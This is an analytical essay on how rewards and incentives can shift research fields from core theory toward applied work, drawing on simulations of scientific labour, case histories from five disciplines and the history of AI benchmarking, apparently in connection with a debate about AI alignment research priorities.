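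The simulation contains 100 laboratories. Each has a power (the probability that it detects a true effect) and an effort level between 1 and 100. More effort produces fewer false positives but takes time, so careful laboratories start fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. After each round the oldest laboratory in a random sample of ten closes. The laboratory with the most credit in another sample of ten then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. Each run lasted a million rounds, and Smaldino and McElreath averaged 50 runs for each setting.

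In the model, a laboratory with power W and effort e mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e). All laboratories start with power 0.8 and effort 75, so this probability starts at 5 per cent. If such a laboratory tested 1,000 new hypotheses, 100 of them true, it would on average publish 80 true findings and 45 false ones. A laboratory with the same power but an effort of 1 would publish 80 true findings and 600 false ones. It would also work faster, so in a given time it would publish nearly nine times as many papers as the first.

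When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. Replication slowed the decline but did not prevent it, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from a finding that failed to replicate. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (2018) reproduced this decline, then tested audits as a remedy.

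The real-world evidence is less direct. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24 and had not risen, although statisticians had been asking for improvement since 1962. Selection would explain this, but so would researchers knowingly running small studies because those are the easiest way to publish. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) explains that selection requires only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and measures of success that people can satisfy without doing good work, not a deliberate strategy.

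The simulated laboratories differ in how carefully they work, not in their choice of problem, as Alice and Bob do. The mechanism would also apply to choice of problem if newcomers copied problems from successful mentors and employers rewarded countable results. But it would then select against slow experiments as well as slow theory, and among theorists it would favour those who prove easy theorems. It could move a field from theory to experiment only if experiments produced countable results faster than theory did.

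The simulation also suggests why applied researchers might need theory. Smaldino and McElreath note that when theory is poor or absent, researchers choose hypotheses almost at random, so fewer of the hypotheses they test are true. When one in ten of the hypotheses tested is true, 36 per cent of the careful laboratory's published findings are false. If theory could raise the proportion to one in two, that share would fall to about 6 per cent without any change in experimental method.

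Fields can also narrow when researchers are not rewarded for output. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates researchers who improve their methods by experimenting, copying successful neighbours or asking an AI system. When the system gave everyone the same advice, it helped only if researchers relied on it moderately and could separate the parts of the problem it handled from the rest. Otherwise they settled too early on similar methods and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each researcher's situation helped in more cases. The model does not distinguish easy problems from hard ones, so it supports only Wentworth's general point that sensible individual choices can leave a field too uniform.

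### Dividing researchers between projects

Anyone who says that a field has drifted too far has to say how its researchers ought to be divided. One theorist in the discussion of Wentworth's post accepted that experimental alignment work was valuable, but argued that an additional researcher would now do more good in the less crowded foundations. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, analyzed such claims about the marginal effect of one more researcher mathematically.

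Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone agrees is more promising, or they can guess and build models. They are rational, so they all choose crystallography, and in Kitcher's story they "are still working on the problem". Each chemist's choice was defensible, but as a result nobody tried the other method. Kitcher saw the same danger in real science. In the 1920s and 1930s geologists seemed to have strong physical arguments against continental drift, and he thought it fortunate that a few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea.

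In the simpler version of his model, a method with n people on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the method responds to additional people. Each new person adds less than the one before. If two methods have chances p₁ and p₂, share the same k and cannot both succeed, the best number of people to put on the first out of a total of N is

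n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Even if the first method is better, the community should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Using invented figures of N = 100 chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the best division puts about 53 chemists on the first method and 47 on the second. This gives an 89 per cent chance of finding the structure, compared with 60 per cent if everyone uses the first method.

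Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists use it. Chemists will switch until nobody can gain by moving. With the same invented figures, they settle with 68 on one method and 32 on the other, and the chance of success is still nearly 89 per cent, almost as high as a perfect planner could achieve.

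Wentworth thinks rewards pull researchers away from the problems that matter, whereas in Kitcher's model they send some researchers to a neglected method. Kitcher's result depends partly on the assumptions that both methods lead to the same prize and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Neither assumption suits an unsettled field. Alice may have learned something useful about why sensor tampering is hard, but she has no result that her colleagues would all recognise.

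In a more complicated version of his model, Kitcher supposed that a method might achieve little until enough people were working on it. A lone chemist who leaves the popular method gains almost nothing, so the whole community can get stuck on that method even though dividing its members between methods would be better. The remedy is for several people to switch together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the graduate students along. Wentworth's plan to bring in a group of physicists with their own venues would serve the same purpose, if theory does need a critical mass.

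Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that the custom benefits society, even though it looks unfair to people who worked just as hard and came second, because it leads scientists to weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it. More of them then join the promising programmes, but some choose less promising ones.

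The argument assumes that scientists receive credit according to the rule. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) object that no central body hands out prestige, which instead builds up as individual scientists hear of a result and attach a name to it. For example, social scientists speak of the Schelling model of segregation, although James Sakoda published a more general model first. Thomas Schelling's later, more accessible book seems to have helped attach his name to it. In a simulation, Rubin and Schneider found that well-connected scientists can accumulate credit without being more skilled, which can move the division of researchers away from the best one. A theorist with few readers could therefore get less credit than a well-known company team for an equally valuable result.

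### An invented example

An invented field of 100 researchers shows what happens when credit does not match value. As in Kitcher's model, a project with n people succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kn), but here both projects, core theory and applied work, can succeed. A success in core theory is worth 10 and k is 0.01, so one researcher has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and 100 have a 63 per cent chance. A success in applied work is worth 1 and k is 0.05, so one researcher has about a 5 per cent chance and 100 are almost certain to succeed.

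The best division is the one at which an additional person would add the same value to either project:

10 × 0.01 × e^(−0.01n) = 1 × 0.05 × e^(−0.05(100 − n)).

The solution is about 95 people on theory and 5 on applied work. Now suppose that success on either project earns the same total credit, shared equally among the people on it. Each researcher compares (1 − e^(−kn))/n for the two projects. The only division where nobody can gain by moving is 1 person on theory and 99 on applied work.

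The equal credit causes the problem, and self-interest alone would do little harm. If theory earned ten times as much credit, in line with its value, all 100 researchers would choose theory and the field would get more than 99 per cent of the best attainable value.

The answer also depends heavily on theory's k, which measures how tractable theory is. In the table below, only theory's k varies, and credit is equal again.

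| Theory's k | Best division (theory, applied) | Expected value | Stable division | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95, 5 | 6.35 | 1, 99 | 1.09 |
| 0.001 | 66, 34 | 1.46 | 0, 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 22, 78 | 1.00 | 0, 100 | 0.99 |

When k is 0.0001, even 100 theorists would have only a 1 per cent chance of success. The best division still includes 22 theorists, because the last few applied researchers add so little, but a field with no theorists loses less than 1 per cent of the attainable value. When k is 0.01, a field with no theorists loses more than 80 per cent.

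Much of the argument over Wentworth's post concerns the size of k. Those who defend streetlighting as good prioritisation are in effect claiming that theory's k is low. Wentworth's claim that physicists can see how to make progress implies that k would be higher with different recruits. The values of 10 and 1 are also disputable. If lessons from today's models carry over to superintelligence, applied work might be worth as much as theory, and with theory's k at 0.01 the best division would then be about 57 and 43.

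These models show how sensible people responding to ordinary rewards could abandon a valuable line of research, but not that alignment researchers have done so. Whoever builds the model has to supply a figure for how tractable theory is, and counting researchers does not reveal that figure. In the example, a field with one theorist in a hundred has lost most of what it could have achieved, while a field with no theorists may have lost almost nothing, even though the two counts are nearly the same.

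## Case histories from five other disciplines

Other disciplines had similar disputes over theory and practice long enough ago that we can see how they turned out. Their histories are useful because we can't learn from models how tractable a field's theory is, and AI safety is too young for us to judge from its results. After the Second World War, applied work took over large parts of bioethics, psychology and economics, though what it displaced was not always core theory. The field of information systems developed without a core theory. In operational research, critics complained that mathematicians had displaced the people who solved practical problems.

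### Bioethics

For much of the twentieth century, English-speaking moral philosophers wrote about moral language and rarely told anyone what to do. Toulmin (1982) complained in *How Medicine Saved the Life of Ethics* that people who hoped for insight into real moral questions got classifications of the questions instead of answers. As Segerdahl summarises the argument, debate outside philosophy departments was stuck between relativists and dogmatists, who deferred to universal principles or religious authority. Doctors brought both sides problems that somebody had to decide. *Medicine-Based Values?* (Wifstad, 2008) gives the example of two patients who need the same treatment when there is only enough for one.

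Toulmin had seen people settle such questions while he was on the staff of the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Congress created it in 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. No more than five of the Commission's eleven members could be researchers. It had to recommend rules for research on fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions.

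In a passage that Benjamin (1995) quotes in *The Value of Consensus*, Toulmin reports that the commissioners usually agreed even on detailed recommendations. When they asked which principles justified a recommendation, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones, so they "could not agree why they agreed". Benjamin treats this as an overlapping consensus, John Rawls's term for agreement among people who reach the same conclusion from different moral outlooks. Toulmin went further. He began to suspect that the principles did not support the group's judgements at all, and only helped each commissioner reconcile those judgements with his or her other commitments.

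The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Commission's short statement of principles, the Belmont Report, remembered more agreement than Toulmin did. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview recorded by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), he says that the commissioners agreed completely on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. But they agreed on the words, and when Beauchamp joined the staff and asked what the principles meant, the staff director said that he wasn't sure and that the commissioners might not be either. Beauchamp then worked on the document for two years. The commissioners found his draft too philosophical and had him cut much of it, including any mention of Kant or Mill. His account is compatible with Toulmin's, since a Catholic and a humanist can both endorse respect for persons and mean different things by it.

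In HHS's *Albert Jonsen*, from the same series, Jonsen, one of the commissioners, describes the statement of principles as secondary at the time to 15 long reports, most of whose recommendations became federal regulations. The principles became famous later, partly because Beauchamp and James Childress built a general book on bioethics around them and split beneficence in two to make four principles. Both interviews took place more than 25 years after the events. Jonsen places the final edit at his home in San Francisco, while Beauchamp remembers a meeting room at the National Institutes of Health. They may be describing different days, but neither interview is a substitute for the Commission's transcripts.

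Philosophers gained work and an audience from bioethics, while theologians lost both. The sociologist John Evans, in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, starts his account around 1960, when scientists thought they were close to human cloning and genetic engineering. The public then regarded theologians as the experts on the ethics of these technologies. Theologians and scientists argued in public about ends, such as whether genetic engineering should serve health, economic efficiency or the perfection of the species.

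In the 1970s government commissions, research review boards and hospitals became the main audience for bioethics. Review board members wanted rules that they could apply to every case and describe as the public's shared values, rather than a debate about what a human being is. A new profession of bioethicists met this demand by taking a few principles as given and asking whether a proposed experiment complied with them. In 1978 the theologian James Gustafson wrote that deciding whether to turn off a patient's respirator had come to resemble deciding whether a carpenter's helper should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour.

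Theologians left these debates when official bodies stopped debating which ends to pursue. Evans does not think they lost their place because they talked about God, and the order of events supports him, since many had already given up religious language in the debates by the early 1970s yet went on taking part. He finds few theologians today in research review or hospital ethics, and more in public argument about what medicine is for. Disagreement about foundations is part of his explanation, because officials who had to make one rule for a divided public needed arguments that did not depend on resolving its disagreements.

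Agreement on cases worked better for some subjects than for others. A later President's Commission considered what access to health care society owes its members. Its staff wanted to call it a right, but most commissioners did not, and the commission settled on a weaker "societal obligation". Benjamin reports that the philosopher Baruch Brody objected, arguing that the commissioners should have set out rival theories of justice and asked society to choose. People who all condemn the same experiment don't need a theory of why it is wrong, but these commissioners disagreed about justice itself.

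The argument about ends also continued outside the profession. Evans writes in *The History and Future of Bioethics* that government became less willing to take bioethicists' advice after the 1980s. According to a review of the book in Commonweal, religious believers who could not make themselves heard through the profession turned to activism, and activists then competed with bioethicists for influence over public policy.

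### Psychology

The American Psychological Association (APA), founded in 1892, was mainly a society of academics until the Second World War. Applied psychologists were so dissatisfied with it that they formed their own association in 1937. The two merged in 1945 under a new constitution, which committed the APA to psychology as a profession as well as a science.

Demand for therapy then grew quickly. The Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers, needed far more therapists than psychiatry could provide, and from 1946 it paid for universities to train clinical psychologists. In 1949 a conference at Boulder, Colorado, recommended that clinicians also train as researchers, which kept their training inside university departments. APA membership rose from about 4,200 in 1945 to about 31,000 in 1970. The historian James Capshew, in *Psychologists on the March* (1999), traces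 the profession's growth to the war, when many psychologists left their laboratories for practical work.

Some experimenters formed the Psychonomic Society in 1959. Others stayed in the American Psychological Association (APA) and tried to change it, and in the 1980s they proposed dividing it into largely self-governing parts for scientists and practitioners. The APA's council supported a version of this plan early in 1988, but the members rejected it that summer. Supporters of the plan had already formed an interim group, which in August voted 419 to 13 to become the American Psychological Society, now the Association for Psychological Science.

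The practitioners took over an association, with its dues, offices and influence in Washington, and the researchers who left certainly felt displaced. But the takeover did not extend to the laboratories or the main research journals, where researchers continued to review one another's papers. Federal money for psychological research also grew after the war, so there were more researchers in 1970 than in 1945, even though they were a smaller share of the profession.

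In the 1940s, the most ambitious candidate for a core theory was Clark Hull's, which tried to derive the behaviour of animals and people from formal postulates about learning. It lost its following in the 1950s and 1960s. Its main critics were other researchers, including rival learning theorists and later cognitive psychologists, who wanted to explain behaviour by what goes on in the mind. Clinicians did not defeat the theory, though someone who knew only that it had declined while clinical practice boomed could easily have linked the two.

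Psychology's foundations were unsettled. In the 1950s the APA sponsored a six-volume survey of psychological theory under Sigmund Koch, who came to doubt that psychology could ever be one coherent science. But unsettled theory isn't needed to explain why practice grew. Medicine rests on much better established science and has a far larger practising profession, because sick people want treatment. Psychology also counts against Pfeffer's view that the more united group takes over, because clinicians were split among followers of Freud, Carl Rogers and behaviourism, who disagreed about what therapy should do.

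### Economics

Unlike psychologists, most economists shared a core theory. They assumed that people choose the best option they can afford and that prices adjust until demand equals supply. *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing* (Hamermesh, 2012) measured how much of the leading research was pure theory. It classified the methods of 748 full-length articles, from one year in each of six decades, in three general journals, the *American Economic Review*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

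| Year | Articles | Share that was pure theory | Number of pure theory articles | Share using experiments or data the authors had assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 86 | 50.7% | 35 | 8.7% |
| 1973 | 119 | 54.6% | 65 | 4.2% |
| 1983 | 125 | 57.6% | 72 | 3.2% |
| 1993 | 136 | 32.4% | 44 | 12.5% |
| 2003 | 135 | 28.9% | 39 | 21.5% |
| 2011 | 147 | 19.1% | 28 | 42.2% |

The numbers of theory articles are calculated from his percentages, which for 1963 leave out 17 articles he could not classify. Most of the remaining articles used ready-made data, such as government statistics. Between 1983 and 2011 the number of theory articles fell by more than 60 per cent, although the journals published more articles in total. But the count covers only three prestigious journals, and by then theorists had their own journals, such as the *Journal of Economic Theory*, founded in 1969, so economists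 as a whole may have written as much theory as before.

*The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (Hamermesh, 2025) added data for 2024 and found that the decline in pure theory had stopped, while experiments and original data accounted for over half of the 248 articles. Galofré-Vilà examined every article in the top five journals from 2000 to 2024 and reports that theory's share fell. The two findings are compatible if most of the fall came in the earlier years.

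Newcomers probably account for much of the shift away from theory in Hamermesh's data. In his original samples, 55 authors published at least one theoretical paper and appeared in more than one decade. Of these, 60 per cent published only theory, 31 per cent published theory first and empirical work later, and 9 per cent did the reverse. In 2024 the average age was about 45 for authors who published theory and about 42 for those who used experiments or original data.

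He suggests several causes without testing them. The internet made it easier to assemble data, and cheap computing made it easier to simulate an economy. Government money helped establish laboratories for experimental economics. Editors may also have concluded that very few of their readers could still follow the theory. Only this last cause involves a fault in theory, which is its difficulty rather than disagreement about it.

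In *The Age of the Applied Economist* (2017), the historians Roger Backhouse and Béatrice Cherrier emphasise that applied work, which economists had always done, gained status relative to pure theory after the 1970s. They had earlier pointed to the John Bates Clark Medal, a prize for American economists under 40. In its early decades the medal often went to theorists, and later it went mostly to people known for applied work. Their distinction differs slightly from the one Hamermesh used in his count. Working out how a government should auction radio licences is applied work, but the resulting paper might contain no data and so count as theory.

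#### Were the foundations unsettled?

Economists' core theory did have a serious gap. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu exposed it in a series of papers between 1972 and 1974. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount available. If p is the list of prices and z(p) the list of excess demands, textbook assumptions about consumers imply three things:

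1. Excess demand changes continuously as prices change.
2. Multiplying every price by the same number changes nothing, so z(λp) = z(p) for any positive λ.
3. The total value of excess demand is zero, so p·z(p) = 0. People who want to buy $10 more bread than exists must be offering $10 more of other goods than anyone wants.

Surprisingly, these assumptions imply almost nothing else about the market as a whole, apart from what happens when some prices get close to zero. For any function with the three properties, there is an economy of perfectly rational consumers that produces it, provided there are at least as many consumers as goods.

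In an economy with two goods, the curve of excess demand for bread against its price might cross zero three times, falling at the first crossing, rising at the second and falling again at the third. Each crossing is an equilibrium, a price at which supply equals demand. If the price rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand, it will return to the first or third equilibrium after a small disturbance, but move further away from the second. Since the theorem allows a curve of this shape, economists cannot show from individual rationality alone that a market has only one equilibrium or that prices will settle there.

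Alan Kirman and other critics thought this left general equilibrium theory, which studies all markets at once, with few implications for real economies. Defenders could reply that the earlier proofs that an equilibrium exists still held. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin also showed that data can refute the theory if economists observe individual incomes as well as prices and total quantities.

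The dates make it hard to blame the gap for the move to applied work. The three economists had published their results by 1974, but the share of pure theory in Hamermesh's sample was higher in 1983 than in 1973. Many theorists first responded to the gap by turning to another kind of theory, game theory, which studies strategic choice and let them analyse one market or one negotiation at a time.

Economists also continued to agree about methods to a degree that Pfeffer envied. Their foundations were incomplete but not unsettled. If applied work took over the leading journals anyway, that kind of change can happen without unsettled foundations. Finalization theory would place economics in the last of the theory's stages, but the fit is imperfect because an important question, whether prices settle down, is still open.

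### Information systems

Information systems is the study of how organisations use computers. Business schools took it up in the 1970s because employers needed people who could do the work. Its researchers borrowed most of their theory from other disciplines, which worried many of them. By the mid-1990s an influential group was arguing that without a theoretical core, the field would lose its subject to stronger neighbouring disciplines. Pfeffer had recently given organisation theorists much the same warning.

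Lyytinen and King (2004), in *Nothing At The Center?*, thought it was a logical mistake to worry that a field without a core theory is not legitimate. Even if a core theory always makes a field legitimate, a field without one may be legitimate for another reason, just as a street can be wet without rain. They noted that universities keep classics, German literature, accounting and history, which have no theoretical core. They added that geologists replaced most of their theory in the middle of the twentieth century, when they accepted that the continents move on plates, and nobody questioned whether geology was a proper subject.

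Lyytinen and King proposed that a field's legitimacy comes from three other things: studying something that people outside it care about, which they call salience; producing strong results; and being plastic enough to move on when outside concerns change. Physicists, for example, no longer treat the efficiency of steam engines as an important theoretical problem. In this account, theory is useful when it contributes to results, but it brings in no resources by itself, because academics in other departments have none to give. They expected that replacing practice with theory at the centre of information systems would hasten the field's decline.

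They also denied that practical work holds back theory. Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics while trying to understand steam engines, and difficulties in building databases led Edgar Codd to the relational theory on which most later databases rely. But these are well-known successes, and they don't show how often work on practical problems fails to produce new theory.

Lyytinen and King's argument counters the claim that a field must have a core theory to be respectable, but it does not show that a field can do without one for every purpose. A historian can explain the fall of a government without a general theory of governments, but an engineer who has to say whether an untried design will fail needs something that applies beyond the designs already tested. Their three conditions are also hard to test, because any field that has survived will seem, in hindsight, to have studied things that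 people cared about. Salience can also disappear quickly. Information systems departments hired heavily during the internet boom of the late 1990s, which then collapsed. Lyytinen and King admitted that this made salience an unreliable support, although they expected demand to recover.

Information systems centred on practice from the beginning and had no core theory for applied work to displace. The reformers wanted theory to replace practice at the centre of the field.

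Something like that did happen in computer science, according to Lyytinen and King. Early computers were slow and had little memory, so theories about efficient calculation were very useful in practice. Hardware then improved, but the theory built around its old limits had become the core of the discipline, and in some universities theorists pushed out colleagues who worked on software and applications. More than one information systems group in a business school began with people who had been pushed out this way. In the early 1990s a committee of the US National Research Council argued that computer science had to return to applications or die out. Orthodox computer scientists protested, but the report influenced what the National Science Foundation funded.

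### Operational research

Operational research began with scientists who helped the British armed forces use new equipment, especially radar, shortly before and during the Second World War. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues found that a large convoy lost about as many ships to submarines as a small one, so the navy could save ships by sailing fewer, larger convoys. The mathematics was simple, but it took skill to choose the right question and persuade commanders to act on the answer.

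After the war, companies hired operational researchers and universities began to train them. Russell Ackoff helped start one of the first American programmes, at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland. In his 1979 paper *The Future of Operational Research Is Past*, he declared American operational research dead, though not yet buried.

Ackoff thought the cause was success in universities. Teachers who had never practised taught students a set of mathematical techniques, and the students then looked for problems that suited the techniques. Managers found the techniques useful for routine tasks such as scheduling and moved the people who used them further down the organisation. Those people then met only routine tasks, which suited the techniques even better. Journals filled with mathematics that few managers could use.

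His deeper objection was that managers face what he called messes, in which many problems affect one another, rather than separate problems with correct answers. For example, a formula might give the best amount of stock for a firm to hold if the demand for its product is known. But if the firm's bonus scheme encourages sales staff to push orders at the end of every month, the formula will treat the resulting demand as fixed, even though the firm could change the scheme. The stock level that is optimal in the model may then be a poor choice for the firm.

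This closely resembles Wentworth's complaint that researchers choose problems because they are easy, though here it was the mathematicians who did so. A researcher could prove a theorem about an idealised warehouse in less time than it took to reform a real one, and journal referees were better at judging the theorem. The people who gained the most academic respect worked furthest from clients, which also fits Abbott's account of professional purity.

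The mirror image is imperfect, because much of the mathematics that Ackoff disliked began with practical tasks such as planning and transport, and would itself count as applied work. His point was that the early researchers succeeded if the client's situation improved, whereas their successors could succeed with a theorem that no client used.

The evidence also comes from one man, Ackoff, who was a founder of the discipline and a former president of its American society. By 1979 he was promoting his own alternative at the University of Pennsylvania, and he wrote a polemic without counting papers or jobs. Practitioners publish less than academics, so a reader of the journals would think that practice had shrunk even if it had not. American societies have given a yearly prize for successful applications since the early 1970s, and British researchers developed methods for working with managers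 on badly defined problems. Practice evidently survived, although it may have lost its place at the top of the discipline.

### The four tests applied

| Field | Was core theory once central? | Did it lose people, money or prestige? | Did applied standards come to judge theory? | Did unsettled foundations contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Yes, if theologians' debate about ends counts as core theory | Theologians lost influence over official decisions; moral philosophers gained it | Yes, in official settings, where arguments had to yield usable rules | Probably, because officials wanted rules that did not depend on agreement about ends |
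| Psychology | Partly; learning theory was prominent but had rivals | Researchers lost control of the APA, but grew in number; Hull's theory lost to other research | Little sign of it | They were unsettled, but demand for therapy explains the growth of practice |
| Economics | Yes | Yes, in leading journals between 1983 and 2011 | Partly; applied work gained status, but theorists kept their own journals | Doubtful; the theory had gaps, but economists agreed on methods |
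| Information systems | No | There was none to lose | Practical standards were there from the start | The field lacked a core, but nothing was displaced |
| Operational research | No; practice was central | No; mathematical work gained prestige | The reverse; mathematical standards came to judge practice | Unclear |

Bioethics comes closest to passing all four tests, but it passes only if the theologians are right about what the core of the subject was. Toulmin would have said that moral theory had lost touch with real questions and that applied work revived it. The same dispute could arise in any field where people disagree about which theory, if any, was central.

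These five cases were chosen because they make good comparisons, so they cannot show how often applied work displaces theory. The fields attracted attention because somebody protested, and the protest is often a large part of the evidence. Toulmin, Ackoff, and Lyytinen and King all took part in the disputes they describe. Where theorists and applied researchers got on well, people had less reason to write manifestos, and a historian looking for cases would probably miss the field.

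The cases also cannot isolate the effect of unsettled theory, because all five disciplines grew up or expanded in American universities after 1945, when government and business were paying for many kinds of expertise. A historian trying to separate the effects of weak theory from those of outside money would have to choose fields before knowing what became of them. The seven disciplines that Lodahl and Gordon's respondents ranked by consensus would be one place to start.

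A single accurately described case can still refute a general rule. Economics is a counterexample to the idea that applied work gains prestige only where researchers disagree about foundations. Operational research is a counterexample to the idea that practical work always prevails over theory. Neither case can be used to estimate how likely applied work is to displace core theory in AI safety, where the researchers, funders and object of study are all different.

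## Interviews, archives and publication counts on AI research since 1956

AI research is a closer precedent for AI safety than any of these five disciplines, because the two fields study the same kind of machine and share employers and staff. For about thirty years AI researchers could not agree on what intelligence was. They then adopted a way of measuring progress that did not depend on a shared definition, and progress became much faster. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, follow this history up to 2021 and argue that the new way of measuring also narrowed the field to a single method.

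The study draws on interviews with 45 people, including early editors of machine learning journals, researchers at technology companies, and former programme managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. It also uses archives, including the papers of the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford. The publication counts come from a keyword search of about 90,000 papers, published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, which was used to estimate how quickly researchers published on each of five approaches to AI. The counts begin several years after the events most important to the argument, so the account of the 1980s relies on archives and people's memories.

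Koch and Peterson distinguish organic from formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, reviewers accept a paper, and over the following years other researchers adopt or ignore its ideas, weighing accuracy against simplicity, cost and explanatory power, among other things. In formal evaluation, someone with authority chooses one or a few measures and standardises the test so that it gives a quick result that needs little interpretation. Researchers can take years to judge a theory about how a bacterium behaves, but doctors need to know quickly and clearly whether a treatment based on it works. Most sciences use both kinds and keep formal evaluation for practical tasks. In AI, according to Koch and Peterson, formal evaluation became the main way to judge the field's core research.

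### Rival schools without a referee

The men who dominated AI for its first decades met at a Dartmouth College summer workshop in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving. John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to come from many simple modules interacting. Outside this group, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units.

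These schools also disagreed about what would make a theory good. A program might deserve credit for resembling the brain, resembling the mind, being simple or being mathematically exact, and nobody could show which mattered most. Experiments did not help much, because computers were so weak that researchers worked on toy problems, such as puzzles and virtual worlds made of blocks, where almost any approach could show some success. The same programs usually failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities they had to search grew exponentially.

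A theorem did settle one dispute. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that Rosenblatt's simplest networks cannot solve a class of elementary problems, such as reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Such a network adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. If it stays silent when both inputs are off and fires when either one is on alone, it will also fire when both are on, which is the wrong answer. The proof does not apply to networks with an extra layer of units, but neural networks attracted little interest until the mid-1980s. Good theory had helped drive researchers away from the approach that eventually succeeded.

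For about 25 years, DARPA could have forced the schools to compete but chose not to. One of its early directors of computing wanted to "fund people, not projects", and in 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, its managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how nervous a speaker seemed. Feigenbaum recalled that agency staff wrote the military justifications for Stanford's proposals. Finalization theory holds that outsiders can direct an immature science, but DARPA funded AI research and let the scientists direct it.

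The arrangement ended after the failure of expert systems, programs that applied if–then rules taken from human specialists. They did well on narrow tasks, such as interpreting the output of a laboratory instrument, and in the early 1980s companies invested heavily in more ambitious systems. But people had to enter every piece of knowledge by hand. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the fact that men cannot have one. By the late 1980s investors had left, start-ups were closing and grants without conditions had become scarce. Researchers call this period an AI winter.

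### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

Speech recognition had an even worse reputation than the rest of AI. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest to show the agency what it was getting for its money. Each team's program would transcribe previously unseen recordings and be scored on the share of words it got right. The winner would receive the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

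Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a program based on explicit rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as a hidden sequence of sounds and learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another and to produce a particular signal. BBN's program won narrowly. Wayne invited five more teams the following year, and BBN's program beat the rule-based one decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's program.

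The contest worked without any agreement about language or intelligence. A team that believes a machine needs a theory of grammar can submit a transcript, as can a team that believes it needs only probabilities, and a clerk with no opinion on the question can count the mistakes. The count is crude, since writing "sheep" for "ship" counts as much as writing "a" for "the". But both teams had accepted it beforehand, so the loser could not easily claim that the winner had answered a different question.

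Researchers in other parts of AI copied the format, which DARPA called the Common Task Framework and others called benchmarking. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA's authority and money made the format normal, and modern benchmarks add a public leaderboard that ranks the models.

Koch and Peterson say that researchers gave up much of their autonomy when they accepted this format, because DARPA now chose the problems. Yet some researchers already wanted stricter tests. McCarthy had asked for better standards in a 1984 presidential address to his professional society. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that machine learning researchers needed better benchmarks by the late 1980s for their own reasons, and that a graduate student, David Aha, set up a repository of datasets that anyone could download. DARPA funded formal evaluation and gave it prestige,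 but did not have to impose it on unwilling researchers.

The contests also displaced no core theory, because the schools had never agreed on one. They are closer to Kuhn's account of how a first paradigm forms around an achievement that others copy, which in this case was a statistical program.

### Learning theory after the applied turn

AI acquired its first widely shared mathematical theory in the 1990s, a decade when theory should have declined if applied work drives it out. Leslie Valiant had published his theory of "probably approximately correct" learning in 1984, and Vladimir Vapnik brought statistical learning theory from the Soviet Union to Bell Labs in 1990. The contests helped move the field towards learning from data, the subject of both theories, though they did not cause either one.

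Valiant's approach tells a researcher how many examples are enough. Suppose a program chooses from H possible rules, one of which is perfectly correct, and picks any rule that fits all m training examples. A bad rule, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, fits a single random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule survives is therefore at most He^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

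m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million possible rules, about 340 examples give 95 per cent confidence that the chosen rule is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. Valiant also required the program to find its rule in a reasonable computing time. Vapnik emphasised simplicity, because a program with too many rules to choose from can fit its training examples by chance.

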